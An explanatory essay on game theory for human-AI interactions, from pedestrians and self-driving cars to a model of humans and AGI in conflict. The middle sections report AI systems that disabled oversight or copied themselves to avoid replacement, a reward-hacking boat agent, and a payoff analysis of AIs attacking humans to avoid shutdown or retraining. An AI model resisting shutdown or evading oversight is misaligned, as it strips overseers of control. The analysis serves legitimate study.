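# Game theory as a way to model interactions between people and AI systems

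## What a game is, and when a person and an AI system are playing one

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Economists have used it for decades to study price wars, and biologists have used it to study animal contests. More recently, researchers have applied it to interactions between people and AI systems, such as when a pedestrian steps out in front of a driverless car. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its first general mathematical form in 1944. John Nash's 1950 doctoral dissertation added the idea of equilibrium that most of the field still uses.

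### A pedestrian and a car at a crossing

A pedestrian and a self-driving car reach a crossing without traffic lights at the same time. A model of the encounter starts with the players, the parties whose choices affect the result, which here are the pedestrian and the car. Each can go or yield. Each outcome has a payoff for each player, a number for how much that player values it. A player gets 3 for going while the other yields, and 1 for yielding while the other goes. If both yield, each loses a little time and gets 2. If both go, they collide and each gets −100. The car's payoffs represent what its makers built it to achieve, which is a quick trip without a collision.

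| Pedestrian's payoff, then the car's | Car goes | Car yields |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian goes | −100, −100 | 3, 1 |
| Pedestrian yields | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

The description of a game also has to include each player's information, meaning what the player knows when it chooses. If both players know the whole table but neither knows the other's choice, game theorists call the play simultaneous, even if the players choose at different times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of two firms that settle their marketing plans months apart, each without knowing the other's plan.

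A strategy is a plan for what a player does in every situation it may face. If the players move at the same time, a plan is just "go" or "yield", or a probability of each. If the pedestrian can see what the car does before she moves, she has four plans: always go, always yield, copy the car, or do the opposite of the car.

A player's best response is the strategy that gives them the highest payoff, given what the others do. If the car yields, the pedestrian's best response is to go (3 rather than 2). If the car goes, her best response is to yield (1 rather than −100). A dominant strategy is one that is best whatever the other player does, so she doesn't have one. The table is symmetric, so the car doesn't have one either.

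A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The crossing game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes. In one, the pedestrian goes and the car yields, and in the other, the car goes and the pedestrian yields. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, because either player could get 3 by going instead.

In a third equilibrium, both players randomise. Let p be the probability that the car goes. The pedestrian's average payoff is 3(1 − p) − 100p, or 3 − 103p, if she goes, and 2(1 − p) + p, or 2 − p, if she yields. She is willing to randomise only when the two are equal, which means 102p = 1, so p = 1/102. The same calculation with the roles swapped shows that she also goes with probability 1/102. Each player then averages about 1.99, and they collide about once in 10,400 meetings.

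In this mixed equilibrium, the pedestrian's payoffs determine how often the car goes, and the car's payoffs determine how often she goes. If her payoff from a collision were −1,000 and the car's payoffs stayed the same, the car's equilibrium rate of going would fall to 1/1,002 and hers would not change. One would expect the pedestrian to become more careful, since she has more to lose, which is a reason not to assume that a mixed equilibrium describes how people behave.

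The table does not single out one of the three equilibria, but custom, law, or a fact that everyone knows about one of the players can.

### A car that everyone knows will yield

Suppose the car's makers program it to yield every time, and pedestrians find out. A pedestrian now gets 3 by going and 2 by waiting, so she goes at every crossing, and the car gets 1 each time.

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used a game of the same kind to conclude that cautious cars would let pedestrians behave with impunity, and that the resulting delay could put buyers off the cars. His summary for planners, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), explains why pedestrians do not behave this way with human drivers. They mostly give way today, even where they have priority, because any given driver might be drunk or looking elsewhere. In the table's terms, human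 carelessness means the car goes with a probability above 1/102. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* uses expected utility, the average of the payoffs weighted by their probabilities, to explain why the size of the harm stops mattering without that carelessness. A crash with probability zero adds nothing to the average, however terrible it would be.

The car that always yields has in effect moved first, by committing to a strategy that the pedestrian can count on. Game theorists call this leader-follower play, or Stackelberg play, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader commits to a strategy, and the follower learns of it and makes a best response. If the leader chooses well, it picks its commitment with that response in mind, and the outcome is a leader-follower equilibrium. Leading can be a large advantage. If the car could commit to going, the pedestrian would yield and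 the car would get 3. A car that always yields has committed to the worse of its two fixed options, for safety reasons outside the game.

A car can also make a partial commitment, such as going with probability 1/100 and making that publicly known. The pedestrian then averages 1.97 if she goes and 1.99 if she yields, so she yields, and the car averages 2.01, compared with the 1 it got by always yielding. Nobody gets hurt in the model because the pedestrian never steps out, but on a real street someone eventually will by mistake, and one time in a hundred the car won't stop. No regulator would accept that. With a milder threat, the car would have to go more often to make the pedestrian yield. If the worst outcome were a fright worth −8 instead of a collision worth −100, the break-even rate, at which the pedestrian does equally well by going or yielding, would rise from 1/102 to 1/10.

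An experiment by Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, is based on that trade. Their model, Sequential Chicken, divides the approach to the crossing into small squares and turns. On each turn, the pedestrian and the car each choose to advance one square or two. The value of any position is the equilibrium value of a two-by-two game whose entries are the values of the four possible next positions, so one can solve the whole approach by working back from the collision point. In the solution, each side becomes more likely to yield as the gap closes, but there is always some chance that it won't. Soni and Fox argue that a car that sometimes enters a person's private space may not need to threaten a collision.

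Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of a small real vehicle running this model. Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts, and their chance of having yielded rose with closeness much as the model predicts. By the experiment's estimate, avoiding a "crash" was worth only 3 seconds of their time. People would value avoiding a real collision far more, but this vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, the pedestrians had to take small, careful steps, and a human on board could cut the power. The operator had to do so three times. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been testing the operator and would not have pushed so hard without the emergency stop. This is a small piece of accidental evidence for Millard-Ball's prediction. However, all the crossings used the same kind of controller, so without an always-yielding car for comparison, we cannot tell how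 much delay the threat saves.

Other evidence on whether people exploit cars that yield is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) lists a virtual-reality experiment by Dommes and colleagues in which 60 participants hesitated before automated vehicles and took longer to cross. It also lists an Australian survey in which 493 people reported being more willing to make risky crossings in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) describes a study by Rothenbucher and colleagues in which most people stepped out without hesitating in front of a car that appeared to have no driver, but took more care when it drove aggressively. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the game's prediction concerns people who have learned that the car will stop, and newcomers in a virtual-reality experiment have not yet learned this.

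Companies now face this problem on real streets. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, was expanding to 15 US cities and more by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Its cars were known for extreme courtesy, but *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that the company has since tried to make them "confidently assertive". A Waymo manager told Bindley that overly passive cars become disruptive, and that busy San Francisco made the change necessary. One pedestrian described a car that started to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front bumper. In game theory terms, Waymo has changed the strategy it commits its cars to, although its reasons concerned traffic in general, not only pedestrians.

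How fast a machine adjusts can also decide who leads. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) had people move a mouse or finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's length depended on the person's action and on a hidden action by a machine with a different goal. When the machine adjusted slowly, the pair settled near the Nash equilibrium. When it adjusted very fast, it became the follower, because it reacted at once to the person's action and the person could see the effect in the bar's length. The pair then settled at the leader-follower equilibrium with the person as leader, and the person did better than with the slow machine.

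In a further experiment, the machine varied its own rule for responding to the person and kept the changes that improved its own result. Play then drifted to the machine's best outcome, at the person's expense, even though people were still responding as well as they could to what they saw. Although each experiment had only 20 participants and a very simple task, the result shows that a player can make the best response at every moment and still lose because the other side chose the rule.

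### Three games that differ in the order of four payoffs

The crossing game is a version of chicken, named after the dare in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. It belongs to a small family of games in which two players each choose between two actions, by custom called cooperating and defecting. At the crossing, yielding is cooperating and going is defecting. The order of four payoffs, from highest to lowest, determines which game in the family it is. If both players cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff.

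| Game | Order of payoffs | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Both defect |
| Assurance game (stag hunt) | R above T and P, and both of those above S | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | One defects and the other cooperates |

In the usual story of the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects are held in separate cells. Each does better by confessing whatever the other does, so confessing, or defecting, is the dominant strategy. Yet both would be better off if they both cooperated by keeping quiet than if they both confessed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in 1950, because they doubted that the Nash equilibrium was the natural solution. The players did not stick to the equilibrium.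 Some writers have since used the prisoner's dilemma to model relations between humanity and advanced AI systems.

The assurance game removes the temptation to defect on a cooperating partner. Two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each alone. In the encyclopedia's example, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare 3, and waiting for a stag alone 0. A hunter should go after the stag only if the partner is at least 75% likely to do the same, because 4 times that probability must be at least 3, the guaranteed value of a hare. A hunter who thinks the partner is equally likely to choose either animal will hunt hare, and both may do so even though both would prefer to share a stag.

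The modeller's choice among the three games matters because each needs a different solution. In the assurance game, it is enough to reassure each player that the other will cooperate. Reassurance doesn't help in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is certain the other will cooperate still does better by defecting. In chicken, the players need a way to settle who goes first.

### Why repetition can sustain cooperation

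Repeating the prisoner's dilemma changes the players' incentives, because each can respond to a defection in later rounds. The harshest response is to cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. Let d be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one, a number between 0 and 1. It can represent impatience or the probability that there will be a next round; the mathematics is the same.

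Against this strategy, a player who always cooperates collects R in every round, and R + dR + d²R + … adds up to R/(1 − d). A player who defects collects T once and then P for ever, which comes to T + dP/(1 − d). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − d) ≥ T + dP/(1 − d).

Multiplying through by 1 − d and collecting terms gives

d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the immediate gain from defecting, and the denominator is the difference between the temptation and punishment payoffs. S drops out because a player who keeps defecting once they start is never the lone cooperator. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the weight must be at least 1/2. If T rises to 9, it must be at least 3/4.

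The condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, however long the game. The argument for cooperation also fails if both players know which round is the last. They defect in that round because nothing follows it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. (Real people tend to cooperate in long games of fixed length until close to the end, so they do not reason this way, or do not expect each other to.) Punishment also requires memory. The controller on Soni and Fox's vehicle decides from the current positions alone, so a pedestrian who took advantage of it at one crossing faced no penalty at the next.

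### When the other side is part of the scenery

Much of what AI systems do can be modeled as a decision problem, in which one party chooses and everything else follows fixed odds. A program that looks for fractures in X-rays can be right or wrong, but the bone does not change in response to the program. An interaction should be modeled as a game when each side's best action depends on what the other chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person, who may see it coming and may kick back. If one side does the same thing regardless, or has an action that is best in every case, the other can treat it as part of the environment.

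When a child runs into the road after a ball, a self-driving car faces a decision problem, because the child is not reacting to the car's braking policy. But people will learn the braking policy of a whole fleet and adjust to it, so the company that chooses that policy is making a move in a game.

Confusing the two leads to an error that Azaria, in *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented* (2022), calls overestimation. Developers often collect data on how people behave, fit a model to it, and build the system that does best against that model. His example is a car that stops on a highway whenever it predicts someone is about to cross, which tempts people to cross highways.

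The crossing game shows how large the error can be. Suppose engineers observe that pedestrians step out in front of human drivers once in 102 encounters. If they treat that rate as fixed, they will expect a car that always yields to get an average payoff of 1.99. But once pedestrians learn that the car always yields, they step out every time, and its payoff falls to 1. The data were accurate when the engineers collected them, but the new car made them wrong by changing how pedestrians behave.

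### Shared, opposed and mixed interests

Two players have shared interests when they rank all outcomes the same way. They have opposed interests when one's gain is always the other's loss, as in a chess match where only the result counts. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game. Most games fall between these two extremes, with mixed interests. In the crossing, for example, the pedestrian and the car both rank the collision last, but they rank the other three outcomes in exactly opposite orders.

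Azaria complains that developers tend to assume either fully shared or fully opposed interests, because they can then take the person to want whatever the system pursues, or the reverse, without modelling what the person wants. He thinks hardly any real interaction fits either extreme. A shop's chatbot helps the customer but also tries to sell, and a navigation app may send a driver down a certain road to collect data about it. I think he goes too far if he means that the extremes have no use. Assistance games, for example, start from shared interests, but only the person knows the payoff that they and the AI system share, so the system still has much to work out.

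### In what sense an AI system is a player

In game theory, a car can be a player without wanting anything. Under a definition that goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938, an agent is anything whose behaviour can be accurately described as consistently making some outcomes more likely than others, and its payoffs summarise that behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples of agents include a bee and a country. An agent "chose" an action if it took that action when another was available. The word doesn't imply deliberation, conscious or otherwise, or feelings.

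The drawback of this permissive definition is that no observation can refute the statement that agents maximise their payoffs, because payoffs are defined as whatever the agents' behaviour seems to pursue. The description can still fail to fit a particular system. If a system's behaviour shifts with the wording of a request, or from one software update to the next, there may be no stable set of payoffs that fits it, and predictions from a game with that system as a player will then be poor.

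A modeller can sometimes read a machine's payoffs directly from its software. Soni and Fox programmed their vehicle with a collision penalty equal to 100 seconds of delay, and the vehicle computed its moves from that number. With most commercial systems, an outsider has to infer the payoffs from the system's behaviour or the maker's stated aims. A car with the single fixed rule "always yield" is hardly a player at all. A pedestrian can treat it like a traffic light, and the other player is the company that wrote the rule.

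## Choosing the players, the moves and the payoffs

At the crossing, the payoffs were easy to agree on because a collision is plainly the worst outcome for both sides. Other encounters between people and AI systems are harder to put in a table, and the modeller's first choices can settle the conclusion before any mathematics starts. The model in Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) is an example. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that would match or outperform people at most paid work and carry out long plans of their own. Salib and Goldstein argue that under present law, humans and these systems would face a prisoner's dilemma in which each side tries to destroy or permanently disempower the other. Their remedy is to give the systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue.

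### The case for expecting conflict

The model has two players, "humans" and "AIs", and each can attack the other or ignore it. Human attacks include shutting the AIs down, retraining them to have different goals, and controlling them completely. An AI attack is anything that would stop humans from pursuing their goals. A player that ignores the other pursues its own goals.

| Humans' payoff, then the AIs' | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
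|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

This table rests on five premises. The first is that the AIs' goals conflict with humans' goals. Developers shape a system's goals only indirectly, by rewarding behaviour in training, and the system can learn something they did not intend. One program trained to race a boat in a video game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. The conflict can be partial. If an AI shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner would be better off replacing it with one that shares 80%, but the replaced AI would then achieve none of its own goals.

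The second premise is that the AIs reason strategically, meaning they can foresee what humans will do and plan for it. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which versions of Claude and GPT-4, after learning that systems with other goals would replace them, tried to disable their oversight or copy themselves to other servers. The third premise is that the AIs have moderate power, meaning they have some chance of winning a conflict but cannot be sure they would.

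The fourth premise is current property law, under which an AI belongs to its owner, who may delete it with the backing of courts and police. The company that shuts an AI down gets the benefit, while the risk of retaliation falls mostly on everyone else. Legal penalties cannot deter the AIs, because they already expect deletion. The last premise is that each side does better by attacking than by being attacked. Since a limited attack invites a counterattack, each side attacks with everything it has.

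If the AIs ignore humans, humans get 5000 by attacking and 3000 by ignoring the AIs. If the AIs attack, humans get 1000 by attacking and 0 by ignoring them. Attacking is therefore the dominant strategy for humans and, because the payoffs are symmetric, for the AIs too. Mutual attack is the only equilibrium, although each side would get 3000 instead of 1000 if both ignored each other.

These numbers do not quite follow from the premises, however. The world is worth 6000 at peace, and a one-sided attacker takes the 5000 that survives, so the attack destroys 1000. Attacking a peaceful opponent leaves the attacker better off only if it destroys less than 3000, or half of the total. Salib and Goldstein assume that attacks bring both gains and losses, but their premises do not imply that the losses stay below half.

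### What happens when the numbers change

Salib and Goldstein say that the relationship between the payoffs matters and the exact numbers do not, which is true for this first table. Two differences determine which game it is: the gain from attacking a peaceful opponent (5000 − 3000) and the gain from fighting back against an attacker (1000 − 0). Both are positive, so attacking is dominant, and changing the sign of either would change the game.

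| One-sided attacker gets | Each gets from mutual attack | Game | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 | 1000 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both attack |
| 2500 | 1000 | Assurance game | Both attack, or both ignore |
| 5000 | −500 | Chicken | One attacks and the other ignores |
| 2500 | −500 | No conflict | Both ignore |

In the prisoner's dilemma, someone has to change the payoffs to keep the peace, but in the assurance game, reassurance is enough. If q is the probability that the other side will stay peaceful, ignoring the other side has an expected payoff of 3000q and attacking has an expected payoff of 2500q + 1000(1 − q), so ignoring is better when q is above 2/3. Inspections and early signs of good faith could raise q above that level.

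In chicken, if humans reassured the AIs that they would not attack, the AIs would do best to attack. Humans could instead commit to attacking, as the car could commit to going, and the AIs would then do best to yield. But the AIs might make the same commitment, which would lead to war. Chicken also has an equilibrium in which both sides randomise. Each attacks with probability 0.8, so they fight 64% of the time and are at peace only 4% of the time.

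The payoffs have to change for both players. If a one-sided attack is worth 2500 to the AIs but still 5000 to humans, humans attack whatever the AIs do, the AIs' best response is to fight back, and mutual attack is again the only equilibrium. The same problem affects one of Salib and Goldstein's suggestions, a device that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs took over. It would reduce what the AIs could win but not remove the owners' reason to shut them down.

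Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that one could model the situation as an assurance game or as chicken. They prefer the prisoner's dilemma because it fits many situations without a common authority, including those between humans, and because it is the hardest of the three to escape, so a remedy has to be unusually strong to work there. The second is a good reason to test a remedy on the prisoner's dilemma, but it isn't evidence that the world has those payoffs. Assuming the worst isn't always cautious either, because if the real game is an assurance game and humans attack in the belief that it is a prisoner's dilemma, they cause a war that could have been avoided.

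*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) favours the assurance game, arguing that mutual cooperation would bring higher payoffs than dominance. It adds that a game with one turn each is too simple to model humans and AGI. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), the outcome depends on the value to the AI of confronting humans minus the value of not confronting them. If the difference is negative, peace is an equilibrium. If it is zero or positive, humans do best to strike first, and conflict is the only equilibrium.

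### Why a ban on switching AIs off might not help

One way to try to remove the AIs' reason to attack is to forbid owners to delete them or change their goals. Salib and Goldstein model this with a new table, in which humans now choose between exploiting the AIs, by making them work mostly for human ends, and ignoring them, while the AIs choose between attacking and obeying. If humans exploit and the AIs obey, humans get 3500 and the AIs get 1500, instead of the earlier 5000 and 0, as though the law had transferred 1500 from humans to the AIs. The other payoffs stay the same.

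On these numbers, the ban prevents the war. Obeying gives an exploited AI 1500 instead of the 1000 it would get by fighting, and exploiting gives humans 3500 instead of 3000. But this result is sensitive to the payoffs. The transfer has to exceed 1000, or the AIs will fight, and it has to leave humans with more than 3000, or they will not exploit. A one-sided attack is worth 5000 here, so any transfer between 1000 and 2000 works. If it were worth more than 3000 but no more than 4000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no transfer would satisfy both conditions. The ban therefore fails when the temptation to attack is smaller, because there is less to divide.

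Their other objection is that the AIs would have no reason to trust the ban. Everything it gives the AIs comes at humans' expense, so humans would always be tempted to repeal it. Humans who expect the AIs to grow stronger would also have a reason to attack while they still can. If the AIs foresee repeal, both sides are back in the game shown in the first table. The peaceful result thus depends on changing the moves as well as the payoffs, because humans can no longer attack in the new table.

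### Can repetition help if an attack ends the game?

The threat of later punishment can sustain cooperation in an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it doesn't work here because a successful attack leaves nobody to punish the attacker. Repetition can still help if the future is worth more to a player than what it would gain by attacking. But if the payoff of 3000 for peace already covers everything a player will ever get from being left alone, counting more rounds adds nothing. Another source of value is needed, and Salib and Goldstein propose trade.

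Trade also poses a prisoner's dilemma. In one example, a buyer and a seller each get 3 if both keep a bargain and 1 if neither does. If only one keeps it, the one who breaks it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Contract law changes these payoffs by letting the victim sue. After damages and legal costs, a breach leaves each with 2, so both do better by keeping the bargain.

A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it. A court could handle a smaller deal, such as an exchange of some computing time for a vaccine. The AI also needs property rights, or its owner could take whatever it earned. It needs tort rights (the right to sue over harm) as well, because people could otherwise extract "bargains" by threatening to damage it.

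Each round of trade gives a player a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 rounds the total exceeds the 5,000 from a one-sided attack. In episode 44 of the podcast AXRP, Salib told Filan (2025) that one can picture the players choosing every day between war and small contracts. At one round a day, 1,667 rounds take about four and a half years.

This arithmetic leaves out discounting, the weight d that a player puts on the next round relative to this one. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. With their numbers, though, there may be no number of rounds that is enough. Endless trade is worth 3/(1 − d), which reaches 5000 only if d is at least 0.9994. At d = 0.999, it never gets past 3000. With daily rounds, the condition allows players to discount the future by about a fifth per year, which seems reasonable. With yearly rounds, it allows 0.06%, which does not.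 (The model is harsher than it needs to be in one respect. Players at peace would presumably keep their 3000 as well, so trade would only have to add 2000.)

The model also assumes that an attack wipes out the attacker's earlier gains from trade. In the appendix's three-round example, a player gets 4 from each round of trade, or a total of 10 from a one-sided attack in any round. Three rounds of trade bring 12, so the players keep trading. But a player who could keep the 8 from the first two rounds would get 18 by attacking in the third. The players would then cooperate only if nobody knew which round was the last.

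Mutual attack remains an equilibrium even if trade is valuable enough to make mutual trade one too, because a player who expects an attack still does better by fighting (1000) than by trading (0). Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their remedy produces an assurance game and doesn't guarantee peace. The more valuable trade is, the less trust it requires. If lifelong trade is worth 5001, a player should trade only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the other will. The threshold falls to 50% at 6000 and 10% at 14,000. The need for trust is one reason Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak and humans would visibly be giving something up.

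The argument for peace also requires trade to stay worthwhile once AIs are better than people at everything. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that a task should go to whoever gives up least by doing it. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she hires a slower accountant for $300. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers for the same reason. An AI short of energy might not, since people need energy too, and then the argument fails.

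Salib and Goldstein cite two findings as evidence that trade brings peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make the mechanism plausible among people, but they provide little evidence about a player that might be able to take everything at once.

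### What critics answer

Filan objected that the dilemma disappears if one side knows it can win. If the AIs could expect 4000 even from a mutual war, they would prefer war to the 3000 they get from peace, so peace would no longer be better for both sides. Salib agreed, and said that this is why the model covers only moderately powerful systems. A similar example in the article shows how power changes the peace terms a side will accept. If war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 40%, so both prefer an equal split. If the AIs' chance rose to 90%, they would expect 72% and would refuse any peace that gave them less.

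Filan also asked whether reputation could replace contracts, as it often does between firms and their customers. Salib replied that reputation works best in small groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and that a large economy of strangers also needs courts. Even an AI with a good reputation could still lose all its money to its owner, because the money belongs to the owner under current law.

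A more worrying objection is that rights would let AIs grow rich and powerful, so that a war would come later and be worse. Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen if trade turned a moderately powerful AI into one with nothing to fear or gain from humans. They would attach duties to the rights, such as a ban on AIs improving themselves without human oversight, and would deny AIs any right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They argue that war is nearly certain without rights, so delaying it is an improvement. This argument assumes that the starting point is a prisoner's dilemma. If it were an assurance game, peace would already be possible, and making the AIs stronger could put it at risk.

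Some experts fear that giving AIs rights would make it illegal to switch them off. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that courts already balance rights against each other and require fair procedures before overriding one, and could do the same with AIs. *Against Coercion* (2026) goes further than Salib and Goldstein and would give AIs inalienable ownership of their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computers they need. It argues that AIs would stay loyal once they had these rights because they would also need the arrangement for protection against each other. That need would give an AI a reason to want some legal order, but not necessarily one that includes humans.

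### Making these choices in other models

A player should be whoever makes the decision and responds to the other side. Salib and Goldstein treat many AIs as one player, reasoning that copies with identical goals act as one if they can coordinate. Treating humanity as one player is more doubtful, and it can distort the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein's own account of property law shows that a company gains from shutting down an AI but suffers only part of the harm from a war, so it will find attacking the AI more attractive than humanity as a whole would.

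The list of moves deserves as much scrutiny as the payoffs. "Attack" in this model covers both a company's routine retraining of an AI and an attempt to destroy all AIs. Salib and Goldstein justify this by arguing that half-measures provoke retaliation. But that is a prediction about how people and AIs would behave, and the model can't be used to test it if it is built into the definition of a move. One check is to add a milder option, such as retraining with compensation, and see whether the equilibrium still holds.

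To set people's payoffs, Azaria suggests inferring their goals from what they do, asking about their goals in surveys, or asking why they took a particular action. He warns that people may not know their own goals, or may misreport them to get better treatment. There is no AGI to survey yet, so Salib and Goldstein's payoff numbers are illustrations. Their model is more convincing the more those numbers can change without changing its conclusion.

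Azaria complains that researchers assume fully shared or fully opposed goals because such games are simpler to analyse. Azaria thinks that even a pistol duel is not truly zero-sum, since both duellists might prefer to miss. Either assumption about goals would remove the question that Salib and Goldstein set out to answer. If the goals were fully opposed, no outcome would be better for both sides than another, so a war would waste nothing and contracts would be pointless. If the goals were fully shared, nobody would have a reason to attack.

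He proposes building systems that pursue a weighted mix of their own payoff and the person's. In the first table, an AI that gives more than 40% of the weight to humans' payoff never gains by attacking. At exactly 40%, attacking peaceful humans gives the AI 0.6 × 5000, or 3000, the same as peace. If humans attack, the AI gets 0.4 × 5000, or 2000, by giving in and 1000 by fighting back. Humans would still attack, which here means switching the AI off, and the AI would let them. The outcome therefore depends on how much the goals conflict, not just on whether they do.

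Finally, a modeller should separate the conclusions that need only the order of the payoffs from those that need their sizes. Dominant strategies and equilibria in which no player randomises depend only on the order. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI safety risks built on two-by-two games, counts 144 such games when they are classified by payoff order and neither player is indifferent between any two outcomes. *GT-HarmBench* uses the 12 that are symmetric, arguing that a regulator and a firm can face the same basic dilemma despite their unequal power. This choice would miss cases like the one above, in which only the AIs' temptation falls and the war happens anyway.

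The sizes of the payoffs affect how much trust an assurance game requires, how often players attack when they randomise, whether a ban on deletion works and how long trade must last. They also matter when Salib and Goldstein add the two sides' payoffs together and call mutual attack the worst result for the world. The order of the payoffs is enough to show that both sides prefer peace to war, but adding them assumes that a unit of value to an AI is worth as much as a unit to a human.

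## Predicting how people and AI systems will play

To predict play from a payoff table, the modeller needs a rule for how players choose. The usual rule is equilibrium, which assumes that each player correctly predicts what the others will do and chooses the best response. The alternative is to model how players actually decide, including their mistakes and their wrong ideas about each other. Equilibrium requires no data on how the players behave, so it is often the only option for systems that don't exist yet, such as the AGI in Salib and Goldstein's model. Modelling actual decisions does require such data, and the resulting model may hold only for the kinds of players the data came from.

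Nash equilibrium predicts some behaviour well. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) turned the prisoner's dilemma into a movement task in which players tried to keep their effort low. Pairs of people mostly settled at the Nash equilibrium. When one person played both sides, using one hand for each, they found the cooperative solution instead.

Experience does not always bring people closer to equilibrium, though. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each hand a third of the time, at random. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* describes research in which people played closer to this mixture when they first met an opponent, then moved away from it to exploit what they had learned. It also describes macaques that faced a computer playing the equilibrium and ended up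 choosing the same hand over 90% of the time. They did no worse for it, because every hand does equally well against a perfect randomiser. When a machine plays its equilibrium strategy, its opponent therefore has no reason to do the same.

### People who usually pick the better option

The simplest way to allow for mistakes is to assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. Under this noisy rationality, the probability that a player chooses option a is

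P(a) = exp(u(a)/t) / [exp(u(a)/t) + exp(u(b)/t) + …],

where u(a) is the average payoff the player expects from a, and the sum in the brackets covers every option. The noise parameter t has the same units as the payoffs. When t is close to zero, the player almost always picks the best option, and when it is very large, the player picks at random.

Suppose the car at the crossing always yields, so a pedestrian gets 3 by going and 2 by waiting. With a noise of 1, she goes with probability e³/(e³ + e²), or 73%. The probability rises to 88% with a noise of 0.5 and to 98% with a noise of 0.25.

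Noise in people's choices can reverse a recommendation. A car's public commitment to going once in 100 encounters was enough to make the pedestrian yield, but yielding raised her average payoff by only 0.02. With so small a difference, a pedestrian who chooses noisily would yield only about half the time.

| | Exact best response | Noise of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Car always yields: pedestrian goes | 100% | 73% |
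| Car always yields: car's average payoff | 1 | 1.27 |
| Car goes once in 100: pedestrian goes | 0% | 49.5% |
| Car goes once in 100: car's average payoff | 2.01 | 1.01 |

When the pedestrian's choices are noisy, the car does better by always yielding, and the threatening car hits someone about once in 200 encounters. To make this pedestrian wait 99% of the time, the car would have to go in about 5.5% of encounters.

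Here only the pedestrian is noisy. If both players are noisy and each allows for the other's noise, they reach a quantal response equilibrium. In the crossing game's symmetric equilibrium of this kind, with a noise of 1, each player goes about 4% of the time, compared with 1% in the exact mixed equilibrium, and they collide about once in 600 encounters instead of once in 10,400.

The formula has two weaknesses that matter for safety. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as dividing the noise by ten, so a noise estimate from a game played for pennies is little help in predicting play for pounds. The formula also makes very harmful mistakes almost impossible. If the car always goes, the pedestrian gets −100 for stepping out and 1 for waiting. At a noise of 1, the formula predicts that she steps out less than once in 10⁴³ encounters. Real pedestrians do so far more often, for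 example because they are looking at their phones. Modellers studying accidents should add a separate rate of inattention that does not depend on the payoffs.

### Thinking a limited number of steps ahead

Noise explains why choices scatter, but people can also be systematically wrong about what others will do. In the standard test, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Economists call this game the beauty contest, after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers tried to pick the faces other readers would pick.

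The target can never exceed 66.7, so guessing higher makes no sense. If nobody guesses above 66.7, the target cannot exceed 44.4, and repeating this reasoning leads to the only equilibrium, in which everyone guesses zero. In level-k models, people stop after a few steps. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) describes the usual levels. A level-0 player guesses at random, with an average of 50. A level-1 player expects level-0 opponents and guesses 33.3, a level-2 player expects level-1 opponents and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. People most often reason at level 1 or 2.

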